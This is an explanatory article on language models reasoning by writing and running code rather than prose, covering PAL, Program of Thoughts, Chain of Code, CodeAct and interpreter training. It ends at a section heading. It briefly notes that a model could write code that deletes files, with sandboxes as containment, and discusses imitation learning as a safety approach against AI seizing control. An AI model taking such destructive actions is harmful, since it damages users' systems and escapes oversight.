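# Reasoning by writing and running code instead of prose in language models

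## What is the difference between reasoning in prose and reasoning in code?

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a question, it can work towards the answer in ordinary sentences, or it can write a small program, have a computer run it, and report the result. The model plans the solution either way. In prose it also carries out every step itself, while in code it leaves most of the steps to an interpreter, the software (usually Python) that runs a program exactly as written. Researchers took up reasoning in code in 2022, mainly to stop models making mistakes in arithmetic. They now also use it to let models work on inputs far larger than a model could take in at once.

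### Why written steps help

Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) uses a rate of about 1.33 tokens per English word. To write a reply, a model takes in all the text so far, computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. Each round uses the same number of layers in the network. So a model that must answer straight away uses as many layers to add 2 + 2 as to total a year's accounts.

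In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) thought this was partly why models of the time could write simple programs but failed at adding long numbers. Without changing the network, they trained models to write intermediate steps into a "scratchpad" before the answer. For 29 + 57, the training text worked from right to left. 9 plus 7 gives 6, carry 1; then 2 plus 5 plus 1 gives 8, carry 0; the answer is 86. The models trained on numbers of up to eight digits and were tested on numbers of nine and ten. Without the scratchpad they failed completely on the longer numbers, but with it they improved steadily as the models got bigger. On this account, the written steps give the model more rounds of computation for a harder problem and keep intermediate results, such as a carried 1, where later rounds can look them up.

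Soon afterwards Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, got a similar effect without training. They put a few worked examples, usually eight, in front of the question. In one test problem, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the examples gave only answers. When the examples also showed the working, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. On GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, the method more than doubled the scores of the largest models. Small models gained nothing, and their chains of thought were fluent but illogical.

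Two controls that Wei and colleagues ran suggest that extra computing time doesn't fully explain the benefit of writing out reasoning steps. In one, the model wrote a row of dots as long as the equation it needed, and did about as well as when it answered at once. In the other, it wrote its reasoning after the answer, which didn't help either. At least for the models of 2022, then, the steps helped only if they had meaningful content and came before the answer.

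Some authors distinguish scratchpads from chains of thought. For example, *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) treats a scratchpad as a store that later steps reuse, and a chain of thought as a plain sequence of steps. The term "prose scratch work" covers both and refers to the intermediate steps that a model writes in ordinary language before its answer.

Developers have since built the habit into their products. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026), for example, tested GPT 5.4 with its reasoning set to "high" and again with it set to "none". The benefit persists in 2026 but is uneven. On questions about long online discussions, *LongSocialBench* (2026) reports that chain of thought raised Claude Opus 4.7's score from 60.0 to 66.7 but left the older Claude 4's almost unchanged (57.0 and 56.9). The differences are much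 larger in *AbductionBench* (2026), a test of finding the best explanation for a set of facts. On its longer inputs, GPT-5.6-Luna scored 27.5% when it answered directly, 85.8% when it wrote three or four steps, and 33.3% when it wrote eight. The lower score at eight steps doesn't show that long reasoning does harm, since harder cases tend to lead to longer chains.

### Twelve invoices, done both ways

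Suppose a shop has twelve invoices, for $120, $340, $560, $80, $910, $450, $500, $275, $1,240, $60, $730 and $395, and takes 10% off any invoice over $500. What do customers owe in total? Prose scratch work might look like this:

> Four invoices are over $500: 560, 910, 1,240 and 730. With 10% off they come to 504, 819, 1,116 and 657. Adding all the invoices in order gives running totals of 120, 460, 964, 1,044, 1,863, 2,313, 2,813, 3,088, 4,204, 4,264, 4,921 and 5,316. The total is $5,316.

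And here is a program for the same job:

```python
invoices = [120, 340, 560, 80, 910, 450, 500, 275, 1240, 60, 730, 395]
total = 0
for amount in invoices:
    total += amount * 0.9 if amount > 500 else amount
print(total)
```

The planning is the same in prose and in code. The model reads the rule, sees that the discount applies to each invoice and not to the total, and copies out the twelve amounts. In prose, it must also compare every amount with 500, work out four discounts and do eleven additions, producing each result as a likely continuation of the text. If it writes 4,104 where it should have written 4,204, the error carries into every later figure and the final answer is $5,216. In code, the interpreter does this arithmetic and prints 5316.0 every time the program runs.

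However, the interpreter does not protect against a bad plan. One of the invoices is for exactly $500. If the model had written "at least 500" in the fourth line instead of "more than 500", the program would have discounted that invoice too and printed 5266.0, with no sign of an error. The interpreter also wouldn't detect an amount copied incorrectly into the first line.

How much this division of labour helps depends on which mistakes a model makes. Wei and colleagues examined 50 wrong answers from LaMDA, a Google model of the time. In 46% of them, the reasoning was right except for a calculation error, a mixed-up symbol or one missing step. The other 54% had serious errors of understanding or coherence. An interpreter would have prevented the calculation errors, but it would still have run code based on a misunderstanding.

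A model also can't reliably replace the interpreter. Nye and colleagues asked a trained model to predict what small Python programs would print, a task that later work calls simulated execution. The model got 20% right when it answered directly and 41.5% when it first wrote out what each line did. Today's models are far better at this, but running the program is still more reliable.

Program-aided reasoning is the general name for having a model write a program that produces the answer when run. Its first two named versions were Program of Thoughts and *PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022).

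A current model can easily handle twelve invoices in either prose or code. With twelve thousand, reasoning in prose requires writing out new steps for every invoice, while the program can still be five lines long if its first line reads the amounts from a file.

### How much a model can take in

Every model has a context window, the largest amount of text it can take in during one call. The question, any accompanying documents and the model's own scratch work must all fit in it. The model Nye and colleagues used for running Python had a window of 1,024 tokens, or under 800 words. Windows are now much larger. Belcak and colleagues list 200,000 tokens for Claude Opus 4.5 and 1.05 million for GPT 5.6 Sol. For comparison, *War and Peace* is about 753,000 tokens long. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, has a window of one million tokens, according to The News International's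 *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 for tough technical tasks*.

Accuracy often falls as the input grows, long before the context window is full. *General Decision Models* (2026) tested Jev, a model that chooses among fixed options, alongside two ordinary language models. Jev got 93.5% right on inputs of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens and 74.5% on inputs of around 20,000. Some of that drop may come from the longer examples being harder in other ways, but position also matters, since all three models did worst when the sentence they needed was near the middle of the text. Researchers call this pattern "lost in the middle" and the broader decline "context rot".

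*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models on documents of 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. All of them did worse on the longer documents, though by widely varying amounts, and most also made up more answers. GLM 4.5 Air, for example, made up answers about things that weren't in the documents 3.37% of the time at 32,000 tokens and 12.43% at 128,000.

*Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) notes that the strongest models have nearly solved RULER, an older and easier long-input test that consists largely of finding facts planted in a text. OOLONG-synth is not close to solved. Its questions require a tally over a whole document, so finding one sentence isn't enough. On PredicateLongBench, at 128,000 tokens, several leading models similarly do quite well until the task gets harder, then drop sharply. Totalling invoices is also a tally, so missing a single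 line makes the answer wrong.

Long inputs also cost more. Belcak and colleagues found that, on three openly available models, each token cost 3.6 to 7 times as much to generate with a context window of 256,000 tokens as with one of 16,000. They also found that strong models lost little or no accuracy on a broad range of tasks when the surrounding software kept their context short. This makes it attractive to leave a long input in a file and let the model read it through code. Recursive language models extend this approach by letting the code make new model calls on small pieces of the input.

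### How much a person can take in

People face a much tighter limit on short-term memory. The psychologist George Miller suggested in 1956 that they can hold about seven items, and Nelson Cowan's review, *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001), lowered the figure to about four. Each item is a chunk, a group that memory treats as one thing, so the letters IBM count once for someone who knows the company. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* (Superbia-Guimarães and Cowan, 2026) puts the limit at three or four chunks and borrows an idea from computing to explain how people manage so much within it. Attention holds a few pointers, each of which leads to details kept elsewhere in memory.

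This limit means that nobody reasons over a long document in one go. It differs from a context window, though, because someone who has finished *War and Peace* remembers a good deal of it without holding it all in mind.

People instead use aids outside their heads, which psychologists call cognitive offloading. *Offloading items from memory* gives the examples of a shopping list, a calendar entry and a calculator. In experiments, such strategies can cut memory errors by a factor of ten or more, according to *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*. Tables and ledgers serve this purpose for larger jobs. Programs go further because they also process the information they store, so a bookkeeper who would lose track at the fifth invoice can total a million of them with a five-line program.

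### Why this matters for AI that imitates people

Some researchers hope to make advanced AI safe by building imitation learners, systems trained to produce what a human would produce in the same situation. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would let humanity die out if they had, so a system that did both would be a very bad imitation of a person. But such a system might have limited abilities. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) points out that even a perfect imitator performs only as well as its source, though it may be faster and more consistent, and *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) finds no reason to expect pure imitation to go beyond the people imitated.

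Very long inputs are an example of this worry. At 300 words a page, a million pages come to about 400 million tokens, nearly 400 times the context window of GPT 5.6 Sol. No human can demonstrate taking in that much text at once, so a model that learns by imitation has no example to copy. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* describes the same difficulty for human workers. If hard problems are split among workers who have fifteen minutes each, a list of a million elements is too big to show to any one of them. The paper proposes giving workers pointers to the data, which they can open piece by piece or pass on unopened, and possibly a computational notebook. People do write programs that process a million pages, so a model has plenty of examples of those to learn from. If it handles a huge input by writing such a program, then perhaps each thing it writes is something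 a person could have written.

Whether that hope is justified depends on the answers to several questions. How does a model turn a question into a program, and does the accuracy come from writing the code or from running it? When does prose work better? How does code process an input that nobody could read? Does the program compute the answer, or only repeat one that the model had already reached in prose? Can people follow and check the result? And when a model reasons in code, is it imitating a human programmer or doing something else that looks similar?

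## How does a model answer a question by writing a program?

In late 2022, two research groups published nearly the same form of program-aided reasoning. Both put example programs before the question in the prompt. Later researchers found a way to handle steps that Python can't carry out, let the model see its program's output and try again, and trained models to use an interpreter without examples in the prompt.

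A question that mixes arithmetic with a judgement about meaning helps to show what each change adds. Suppose a shop refunds 15% of the price to every customer who complains, and three customers write in:

- Kettle, $84: "Works perfectly, thank you."
- Toaster, $136: "Lovely. It broke on day two."
- Pan, $59: "The lid doesn't fit."

Python can easily calculate a refund of 15% of a price. But it has no built-in way to tell that the toaster message is a complaint, and the message is harder to classify because it opens with praise.

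### PAL: example programs and a single run

Gao and colleagues took worked examples that earlier researchers had used for chains of thought and rewrote them as programs. They turned each prose step into a comment, a note starting with # that Python ignores, and added a line of code that carried out the step. They left out the final answers because Python would compute them. They then gave the model a few of these examples followed by a new question. The model wrote a program in the same style, and Python ran it once.

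For the refund question, a program in this style might look like this:

```python
# The kettle message is thanks, so there is no refund.
# The toaster message is a sarcastic complaint about a $136 item.
toaster = 136
# The pan message is a complaint about a $59 item.
pan = 59
# The shop refunds 15% of the price of both.
answer = (toaster + pan) * 15 / 100
```

A program's state is the set of values that its variables hold at a given moment. Python skips the comments, so the state changes three times:

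| Line | State afterwards |
|---|---|
| `toaster = 136` | toaster = 136 |
| `pan = 59` | toaster = 136, pan = 59 |
| `answer = ...` | toaster = 136, pan = 59, answer = 29.25 |

The answer is $29.25. Python did the arithmetic, but the model sorted the messages while writing the program. If it had taken "Lovely" at face value and left out the toaster, the program would still have run without an error and given $8.85. One of the examples that Gao and colleagues wrote works the same way. It asks how many vegetables are in a list that also includes a chair, two tables and three fridges. The program lists only the vegetables and adds up their quantities, with a comment that the furniture and fridges don't count.

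Gao and colleagues tested the method on 13 tasks: eight sets of school maths problems, three tasks about objects and dates, and two that suit a simple program, such as counting. They mostly used Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, and compared its programs with its chains of thought. On the GSM8K word problems, Codex got 72.0% right with programs and 65.6% with prose. On the counting task, it got 96.7% right with programs and 73.0% with prose.

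The gap was much wider when the numbers were large. For GSM-Hard, the researchers replaced one number in each GSM8K problem with a random number of up to seven digits. The score with prose fell to 23.1%, while the score with programs fell only to 61.2%. They also compared 25 pieces of prose reasoning from GSM-Hard with the model's reasoning on the original problems. In 16 of them the reasoning was nearly identical, which suggests that the model's method was usually still right but its arithmetic was wrong.

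Variable names affect how well the model does, although Python treats `toaster` and `x7` alike. When Gao and colleagues removed the comments and replaced the names with random characters, the programs did worse than prose on the tasks they checked. Descriptive names presumably help the model keep track of what each number stands for. On maths problems, adding comments to programs with descriptive names brought no further benefit.

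### Program of Thoughts: leaving the computation to Python

Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022) argued in *Program of Thoughts Prompting* that a model should express the reasoning and leave all the computation to an interpreter. One reason is that errors become more likely as a calculation is repeated. A model that gets each addition right 90% of the time has less than a 1% chance of getting fifty in a row right.

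A program can also solve equations. To find an interest rate, it can declare the rate as an unknown, write an equation the rate must satisfy, and call SymPy, a Python library for algebra. The model only has to set up the equation, because SymPy solves it.

Gao and colleagues reused existing examples in PAL's prompts wherever they could, while Chen and colleagues wrote their own for Program of Thoughts and picked the best four to eight for each set of problems. Chen's example programs have descriptive variable names but almost no prose. When Chen and colleagues gave the model an instruction but no examples, it sometimes wrote its reasoning in comments instead of in code, so they made the # character slightly less likely to appear. For the refund question, a Program of Thoughts answer could be the PAL program without its comments, which would not explain why the kettle is missing.

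Chen and colleagues compared programs with prose on five sets of maths problems and three sets of questions about company finances. With examples in the prompt, programs scored about 8 percentage points higher on the maths and 15 higher on the finance. The difference was especially large on FinQA, a finance set whose figures often run into the millions. Codex scored 64.5% on it with programs and 40.4% with prose, even though the researchers marked the prose answers more leniently to allow for rounding. GPT-4, a stronger model, still did better with programs, scoring 74.0% against 58.2% on FinQA and 97.2% against 92.0% on GSM8K.

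In a direct comparison, Program of Thoughts and PAL scored about the same on GSM8K (71.6% and 72.0%), but Program of Thoughts scored higher on SVAMP (85.2% to 79.4%). The choice of examples may explain this, since Gao and colleagues deliberately did not tune PAL's examples.

Breaking the work into steps helped in code, as it does in prose. When Chen and colleagues asked for a single equation instead of a step-by-step program, the GSM8K score dropped from 71.6% to 45.8%. Naming the variables a, b and c lowered the score from 71.6% to 60.2%.

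They also examined 198 answers marked wrong on one of the finance sets. In 47% the program used a wrong value, in 33% the logic was wrong, and 15% had both errors. They judged the remaining 5% to be correct. So when Python does the arithmetic, most errors come from misreading the data or planning the calculation badly.

Sometimes a program's output isn't the final answer. In one problem, the program calculates that two trains meet 2.05 hours after 11 a.m., but the answer has to be a time of day. Chen and colleagues passed the 2.05 back to the model, which finished the problem in prose. This was a simple way to combine code and prose, but the prose could only come after the program had ended.

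### Chain of Code: lines that Python can't run

In *Chain of Code*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) wanted to combine reasoning in code and in prose within a single program. Their main example is counting how often someone is sarcastic in a text. Counting is easy in Python, but nobody can write a rule for sarcasm that covers every case. So they let the model write a program that calls a function named `is_sarcastic`, as if such a rule existed.

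Software then tries to run each line of the program in order in Python. If Python reports an error, the software gives the model the question, the earlier lines and the program's state so far, and the model writes what the state should be after the line. Python then continues from the next line with the updated state.

The refund question fits this method well:

```python
messages = [(84, "Works perfectly, thank you."),
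            (136, "Lovely. It broke on day two."),
            (59, "The lid doesn't fit.")]
total = 0
for price, text in messages:
    complaint = is_complaint(text)
    total += price if complaint else 0
answer = total * 15 / 100
```

No function called `is_complaint` exists, so the model has to work out that line each time the loop reaches it:

| Line | Carried out by | Values afterwards |
|---|---|---|
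| `messages = ...` | Python | messages = the three prices and texts |
| `total = 0` | Python | total = 0 |
| `for ...` (kettle) | Python | price = 84, text = "Works perfectly, thank you." |
| `complaint = ...` | Model | complaint = False |
| `total += ...` | Python | total = 0 |
| `for ...` (toaster) | Python | price = 136, text = "Lovely. It broke on day two." |
| `complaint = ...` | Model | complaint = True |
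| `total += ...` | Python | total = 136 |
| `for ...` (pan) | Python | price = 59, text = "The lid doesn't fit." |
| `complaint = ...` | Model | complaint = True |
| `total += ...` | Python | total = 195 |
| `answer = ...` | Python | answer = 29.25 |

The answer is the same as before, but the model now judges one message at a time while the program runs, and each judgement appears in the state. The same program would work for three thousand messages, whereas the PAL program would need a new line for every complaint. Recursive language models use a similar arrangement for very long inputs.

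One drawback of the method is that the model takes over after any error, including one caused by an ordinary bug. If a line contained a misspelt variable name, the model would guess what the line was meant to do, and the program would continue.

Li, Liang and colleagues tested Chain of Code on BIG-Bench Hard, 23 tasks that earlier models did poorly on. Some are algorithmic, such as sorting words, and others depend on language, such as recommending a film. With three examples per task, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 averaged 84% with Chain of Code, 72% with chain of thought and 55% when it answered directly. Human raters averaged 68%.

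The improvement over prose came from the algorithmic tasks, where Chain of Code averaged 95% and chain of thought 71%. On the language tasks, both averaged 74%. Python alone averaged 48% over the whole collection, but that figure is a poor guide to how well PAL or Program of Thoughts performs, because programs that can't run count as failures, and on many language tasks none of them could run.

As with Program of Thoughts, a stronger model gained less. GPT-4 scored 91% with Chain of Code and 88% with chain of thought. The advantage also shrank when the examples in the prompt came from unrelated tasks. In that setting, text-davinci-003 scored 61% with Chain of Code and 55% with chain of thought.

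The researchers also used the method to control a robot arm. In one task the arm had to sort objects into compost and recycling. Python ran the camera and the arm, and the model decided what was compostable.

### CodeAct: reading the output and trying again

PAL and Program of Thoughts normally run a program once, so a small mistake can prevent a correct answer. Two example programs in the paper by Chen and colleagues contain such a mistake. One stores a number as `numb_of_chickens` and then refers to `num_of_chickens`, which would make Python stop with an error. A person would read the error message and fix the name.

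Gao and colleagues kept to a single run for simplicity, but mentioned that a model could also receive results partway through. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*, built their system, CodeAct, around this exchange. The model writes code, the interpreter runs it, and the output or error message goes back into the model's context window. The model then writes more code or gives its answer.

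The software that manages this loop is part of what developers call a harness. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines a harness as the code that wraps around a model and controls how it is called, which includes building prompts, running tools and tracking state.

Suppose a model in such a loop starts with the Chain of Code program above. This time there is nothing to stand in for the missing function, so Python stops and returns the message `NameError: name 'is_complaint' is not defined`. The model reads the error, judges the three messages itself and writes a second piece of code:

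```python
flags = [False, True, True]
total = sum(price for (price, text), flag in zip(messages, flags) if flag)
print(total * 15 / 100)
```

The second line matches each message with its flag and adds up the prices of the complaints. If the interpreter keeps its variables between runs, `messages` is still there from the first attempt:

| Attempt | Line | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `messages = ...` | messages = the three prices and texts |
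| 1 | `total = 0` | total = 0 |
| 1 | `for ...` | price = 84, text = "Works perfectly, thank you." |
| 1 | `complaint = ...` | error, and the values stay as they were |
| 2 | `flags = ...` | flags = [False, True, True] |
| 2 | `total = ...` | total = 195 |
| 2 | `print(...)` | prints 29.25 |

The model reads 29.25 and replies that the shop refunds $29.25. The error helped because Python could detect it. If the model misjudged a message, the mistake would still go unnoticed unless the model checked its own work.

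Interpreters differ in whether they keep variables between runs. The one in *Self-Evolve With a Reference* (2026) starts afresh for every piece of code, which may run for up to 30 seconds and use up to 1 GB of memory. With that setup, the second attempt would have to define `messages` again. Such limits also contain the damage from bad code. Chen and colleagues pointed out that a model could write a program that deletes files, and they stopped their programs from loading extra modules. Later systems generally run the code in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the rest of the computer.

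Wang and colleagues designed CodeAct for agents, models that carry out tasks with tools such as web browsers and booking systems. Agents often write one command per turn in a fixed format. With code, an agent can put several commands into one program, such as a loop that looks up the fares to ten cities and keeps the lowest.

The researchers compared code with two fixed formats, plain-text commands and commands in JSON, a standard data format. They used 82 tasks that usually needed several tools, and allowed up to ten turns per task. Code did at least as well as both alternatives for 12 of the 17 models. The best model, a version of GPT-4, completed 74.4% of the tasks with code, 53.7% with plain text and 52.4% with JSON. With code, it also needed about two fewer turns on average. Most of the openly available models completed so few tasks in any format that their results are weak evidence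 about which format is best.

This experiment doesn't measure the value of trying again, because the models could see results and continue in all three formats. *ToRL* (Li, Zou and Liu, 2025), a later study of models trained with an interpreter, gives some idea of that value. A small model's average accuracy on maths tests rose by about 2 percentage points when it could run code twice per problem instead of once.

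### Training models to use an interpreter

In most of the work so far, researchers told a model to write code or showed it how. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a wider move away from this, in which developers first relied on prompts, then trained models to copy good examples of tool use, and then turned to reinforcement learning. There, a model attempts many problems, and training makes it more likely to repeat what it did in the attempts that succeeded.

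In *ReTool*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2025) combined the last two stages. They took written solutions to maths problems and replaced calculations done by hand with code and its output. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to imitate the edited solutions, then gave it new problems and an interpreter. Whenever the model finished a piece of code, the software paused it, ran the code, inserted the output or error message into the text and let the model continue. The model received +1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one, with no separate reward for using code.

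On the 2024 AIME, a demanding American maths contest for school students, the model scored 26.7% before any training, 40.9% after imitation and 67.0% after reinforcement learning. A version trained to reason only in text reached 40.0%, despite taking more than twice as many steps of reinforcement learning.

Code helped on one problem that asks for the largest four-digit number that becomes divisible by 7 whenever any one of its digits is changed to 1. Before reinforcement learning, the model worked through a long series of equations about remainders in text and got the wrong answer, 5624. Afterwards, it wrote a loop that searched through the possible digits and found 5694.

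Li, Zou and Liu skipped the imitation stage and went straight to reinforcement learning. Early in training, the share of answers containing code rose from 40% to 80%. Their larger model scored 43.3% on the 2024 AIME, about 14 percentage points higher than a model trained the same way without an interpreter. The test has only 30 problems, so the difference is about four problems.

They also tried penalising code that failed to run, but this didn't improve results. They suspected the penalty pushed the model towards code too simple to be useful. *CoRT* (2025) penalised an answer only if every piece of code in it failed.

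By the end of ReTool's training, Feng and colleagues' model used code on nearly 98% of the problems. On contest maths, it seems to have learned to use code almost always, and to start earlier in its answer. Researchers often describe this training as teaching a model when to use code, and Hu and colleagues credit ReTool with reducing unnecessary calls to tools, but Feng and colleagues' figures don't show such a reduction. These tests also can't show whether the model would answer a question without code when it didn't need it.

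Newer models that reason at length in text can be reluctant to use code. In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Python to two Qwen3 models of this kind. The models hardly ever ran any code, yet having Python available lowered their scores on a set of hard maths problems, from 54.3% to 50.3% for the smaller model and from 66.0% to 58.0% for the larger one. The researchers suggest that the change of setting disrupted the models' usual reasoning.

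Cheng and colleagues fixed this by training the Qwen3 models to imitate a stronger model on problems where code clearly helped, then applying reinforcement learning. On the same hard problems, the larger model then scored 82.5% with Python and 71.0% without it. On the 2025 AIME, it scored 99.2% with Python and 89.2% without it.

When the smaller model was trained to imitate only solutions that used code, its score without an interpreter dropped from 54.3% to 34.1%. It kept writing programs and made up their output, often until it ran out of space. Adding examples of solutions written entirely in text raised the score to 49.0%.

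A model can also run code and then ignore the result. *When to Trust Tools?* (2026) calls this "Tool Ignored" and proposes a method for deciding when a model should accept the interpreter's output.

### How current models use code

Running code is now a standard part of how models work. In October 2023, GPT-4 usually failed when Li, Liang and colleagues asked it, in text, which holiday falls 314 days after Valentine's Day in 2024. By December, the current version was writing code and getting the right answer, Christmas Eve. van Duijn and colleagues list writing and running code among the basic abilities of today's agents, along with browsing the web. *AIR* (2026) applies the same loop to questions about images.

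Models differ in how they use an interpreter. Cheng and colleagues compared GPT-OSS-120B, an openly available OpenAI model, with MiniMax-M2.7. Both scored 99.2% on the 2025 AIME with access to Python. GPT-OSS-120B used it on 99.7% of problems and wrote many short pieces of code that built on each other. MiniMax-M2.7 used it on 66.4% and tended to write longer programs that each started from scratch.

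Models have also come to use code for more purposes since 2022, at least in maths. Cheng and colleagues sorted their larger model's correct solutions by the code's main purpose. In these solutions, the model used code more often to explore a problem than to do a calculation it had already planned. For example, it would compute several small cases to look for a pattern, or search through many combinations.

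## Does the accuracy come from writing code or from running it?

The accuracy comes mostly from running the code, at least on problems that an exact procedure can solve. When a model writes a program and then works out the result in its own text, it does about as well as when it reasons in prose, but it scores far higher when Python runs the same program.

Most experiments can't show whether the accuracy comes from writing code or from running it, because they compare prose with executed code, which changes both the notation and what carries out the steps. The notation might help a model to plan, because a program has to name every quantity and put the steps in a definite order. In program-aided reasoning, Python then carries out those steps, which the model has to do itself in prose. So when PAL beat chain of thought on school maths problems, the reason could have been the notation, the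 use of Python to carry out the steps, or both.

### One program, two executors

In *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of writing code from the effect of running it by adding a middle case. Each model first answered a problem in prose, with code forbidden. In the middle case, called simulated execution, it wrote a Python program for the same problem, traced in text what the program would do, and gave an answer. Finally, the researchers ran that program in Python. For the twelve invoices, a model in the middle case would write the five-line program and then keep the running total itself in text.

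The 40 tasks covered arithmetic, sorting, searching text, finding routes through networks, and hard optimisation problems such as planning the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Six models attempted each of the 1,113 problems three times by each method, which gave 20,034 sets of three results, one per method.

| Route | Notation | Executor | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | English | Model | 17.21% |
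| Simulated execution | Python | Model | 17.37% |
| Executed code | Python | Interpreter | 48.84% |

Changing the notation changed accuracy by about 0.15 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.30 to 0.61, so there may be no difference. Changing the executor added 31.47 points. All six models gained from execution, from 23.5 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 36.9 for Codestral, and the gain grew as the problems got harder.

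Simulation and execution used the same programs, so their results can be compared case by case. Only execution was right in 33.08% of cases, and only simulation was right in 1.61%. The other two figures below can be calculated from the totals.

| | Python's answer right | Python's answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model's simulation right | 15.76% | 1.61% |
| Model's simulation wrong | 33.08% | 49.55% |

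The left-hand column covers correct programs. When the models traced these in text, they got the wrong answer for about two thirds of them. The right-hand column covers programs that were wrong or crashed, and tracing these led to the right answer in only about 3% of cases. Even that figure may overstate how often tracing fixes a program's mistake, since a model can ignore its own program and answer from the question.

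Executed code still failed on just over half of the problems. About 70% of the failures that Tong and colleagues classified were programs that ran normally but returned a wrong answer. The rest had syntax errors, crashed or ran out of time.

Every route scored 0% on ten of the 40 tasks, including some sorting and scheduling tasks. These models can write a program that sorts a list, so I suspect the required answer format or the task setup caused these failures.

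 Leaving those tasks out would raise the three averages to about 19%, 19% and 54%, with the same pattern.

The experiment was narrower than the paper's title suggests. The six models were small or old by 2026 standards. Every answer had to fit a fixed format, and every task had an exact algorithm and a single correct answer that software could check. The result therefore doesn't extend to questions without an exact algorithm, such as whether a customer is complaining.

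Tong and colleagues also tested two stronger models on 350 of the problems. GPT-5.4 scored 42.57% in prose, 41.43% with simulation and 54.01% with execution, so the pattern held but the gap was much smaller. The results for Claude Opus 4.6 are too incomplete to show whether prose or code works better. It scored 52.73% in prose, 73.42% with simulation and 77.54% with execution, but those percentages cover only 330, 158 and 138 answers respectively. Counted over all 350 problems, prose produced the most correct answers, with 174 against 116 for simulation and 107 for execution.

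### Does prose contain anything that code leaves out?

Tong and colleagues propose a simple mathematical model to explain why the notation made so little difference. In it, a piece of reasoning is a list of numbers with two parts. The core contains whatever determines the answer, such as the rule that invoices over $500 get 10% off. The surface contains everything else, such as variable names or the choice between "add them up" and "find the total".

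In this model, code and prose share the same core. Prose has all the surface variation of code and more, because English offers more ways to say the same thing. The main assumption is that, once the core and the code's surface are fixed, this extra variation averages to zero and doesn't help predict the answer.

For any fixed rule that predicts the answer as a weighted sum of these numbers, the average squared error is the sum of the error from the core, the noise in the answer, and a penalty for any weight the rule puts on the surface. The first two are the same for code and prose. The penalty grows with surface variation, so it is at least as large for prose as for code. The rule's average squared error is therefore never higher for code than for prose.

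The proof is sound, but its result depends almost entirely on the assumption. If prose sometimes contains useful information that the program leaves out, such as a doubt about what the question means, the result no longer follows. A language model is also very different from a weighted sum.

To test the idea on real models, Tong and colleagues had models translate their programs into prose, then gave a model the question with either the translation or the original prose reasoning. They found no significant difference between the two across three models, though this doesn't prove that they are equal. In a more detailed test, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 32.7% with the question alone, 55.7% with the original prose, and between 42.4% and 50.0% with translated programs, depending on how many example translations the prompt contained. More examples generally narrowed the gap with the original prose,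 so poor translation may explain some of it. The programs may also have lacked something that the prose had.

### How small errors add up

A model can fail to trace a correct program partly because errors build up, as Chen and colleagues described for repeated additions. If each step is right with probability *p*, regardless of earlier steps, and one wrong step spoils the result, the chance of getting all *n* steps right is *p*ⁿ. With *p* = 0.999 and 1,000 steps, this is about 37%.

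In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) calculated how many steps a task can have before the chance of success falls to a given level *s*. With accuracy *p* per step, the limit is ln(*s*)/ln(*p*). For a 50% chance of success, a model that is 99% accurate per step can manage about 69 steps, one that is 99.9% accurate about 693, and one that is 99.99% accurate about 6,930. Each of these improvements would barely change the score on a short test, but it makes the feasible task ten times longer. An interpreter's error rate is so low that the number of steps hardly matters, which fits the widening gap that Tong and colleagues saw on harder problems.

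The formula assumes that steps are independent, but a language model's steps aren't. The model may correct an earlier mistake, in which case it does better than *p*ⁿ. It may also do worse, because one mistake can lead to others.

Sinha and colleagues demonstrated the second effect with a task that needs no planning. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Most models got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best of this group, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns when it had to answer without scratch work. The researchers then edited the earlier turns to vary the number of wrong totals. Models were less accurate at turn 100 when the history contained more errors, even though each turn counted as right if the model updated the previous total correctly.

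Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer didn't have this problem. This reasoning also allowed much longer runs. When Sinha and colleagues asked for many additions in a single turn, GPT-5 handled 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would imply about one error in 10,000 steps.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose a different reason why *p*ⁿ fits poorly. In their account, a model's attention, the mechanism that picks out the relevant parts of the text, is slightly off at every point. These inaccuracies are related, so they build up over a long input, and the model writes a wrong token once the total crosses a threshold. The paper's formula has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate *r* and a count *q* of the directions in which the model can plausibly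 go wrong. When *q* is 2, the accuracy on a task of length *c* is 1 − e^(−1/(*rc*²)).

This curve stays flat for longer than *p*ⁿ and then drops faster. If a model is right 63% of the time at length 100, *p*ⁿ predicts about 80% accuracy at length 50, and the new formula predicts about 98%. At length 200, the predictions are 40% and 22%. Raju and Netrapalli tested their formula on eight tasks with three models and about 200,000 prompts, and it fitted well in most cases. It failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, perhaps because the model used different methods for numbers of different lengths. When they made the model follow one set method, the formula fitted.

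### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

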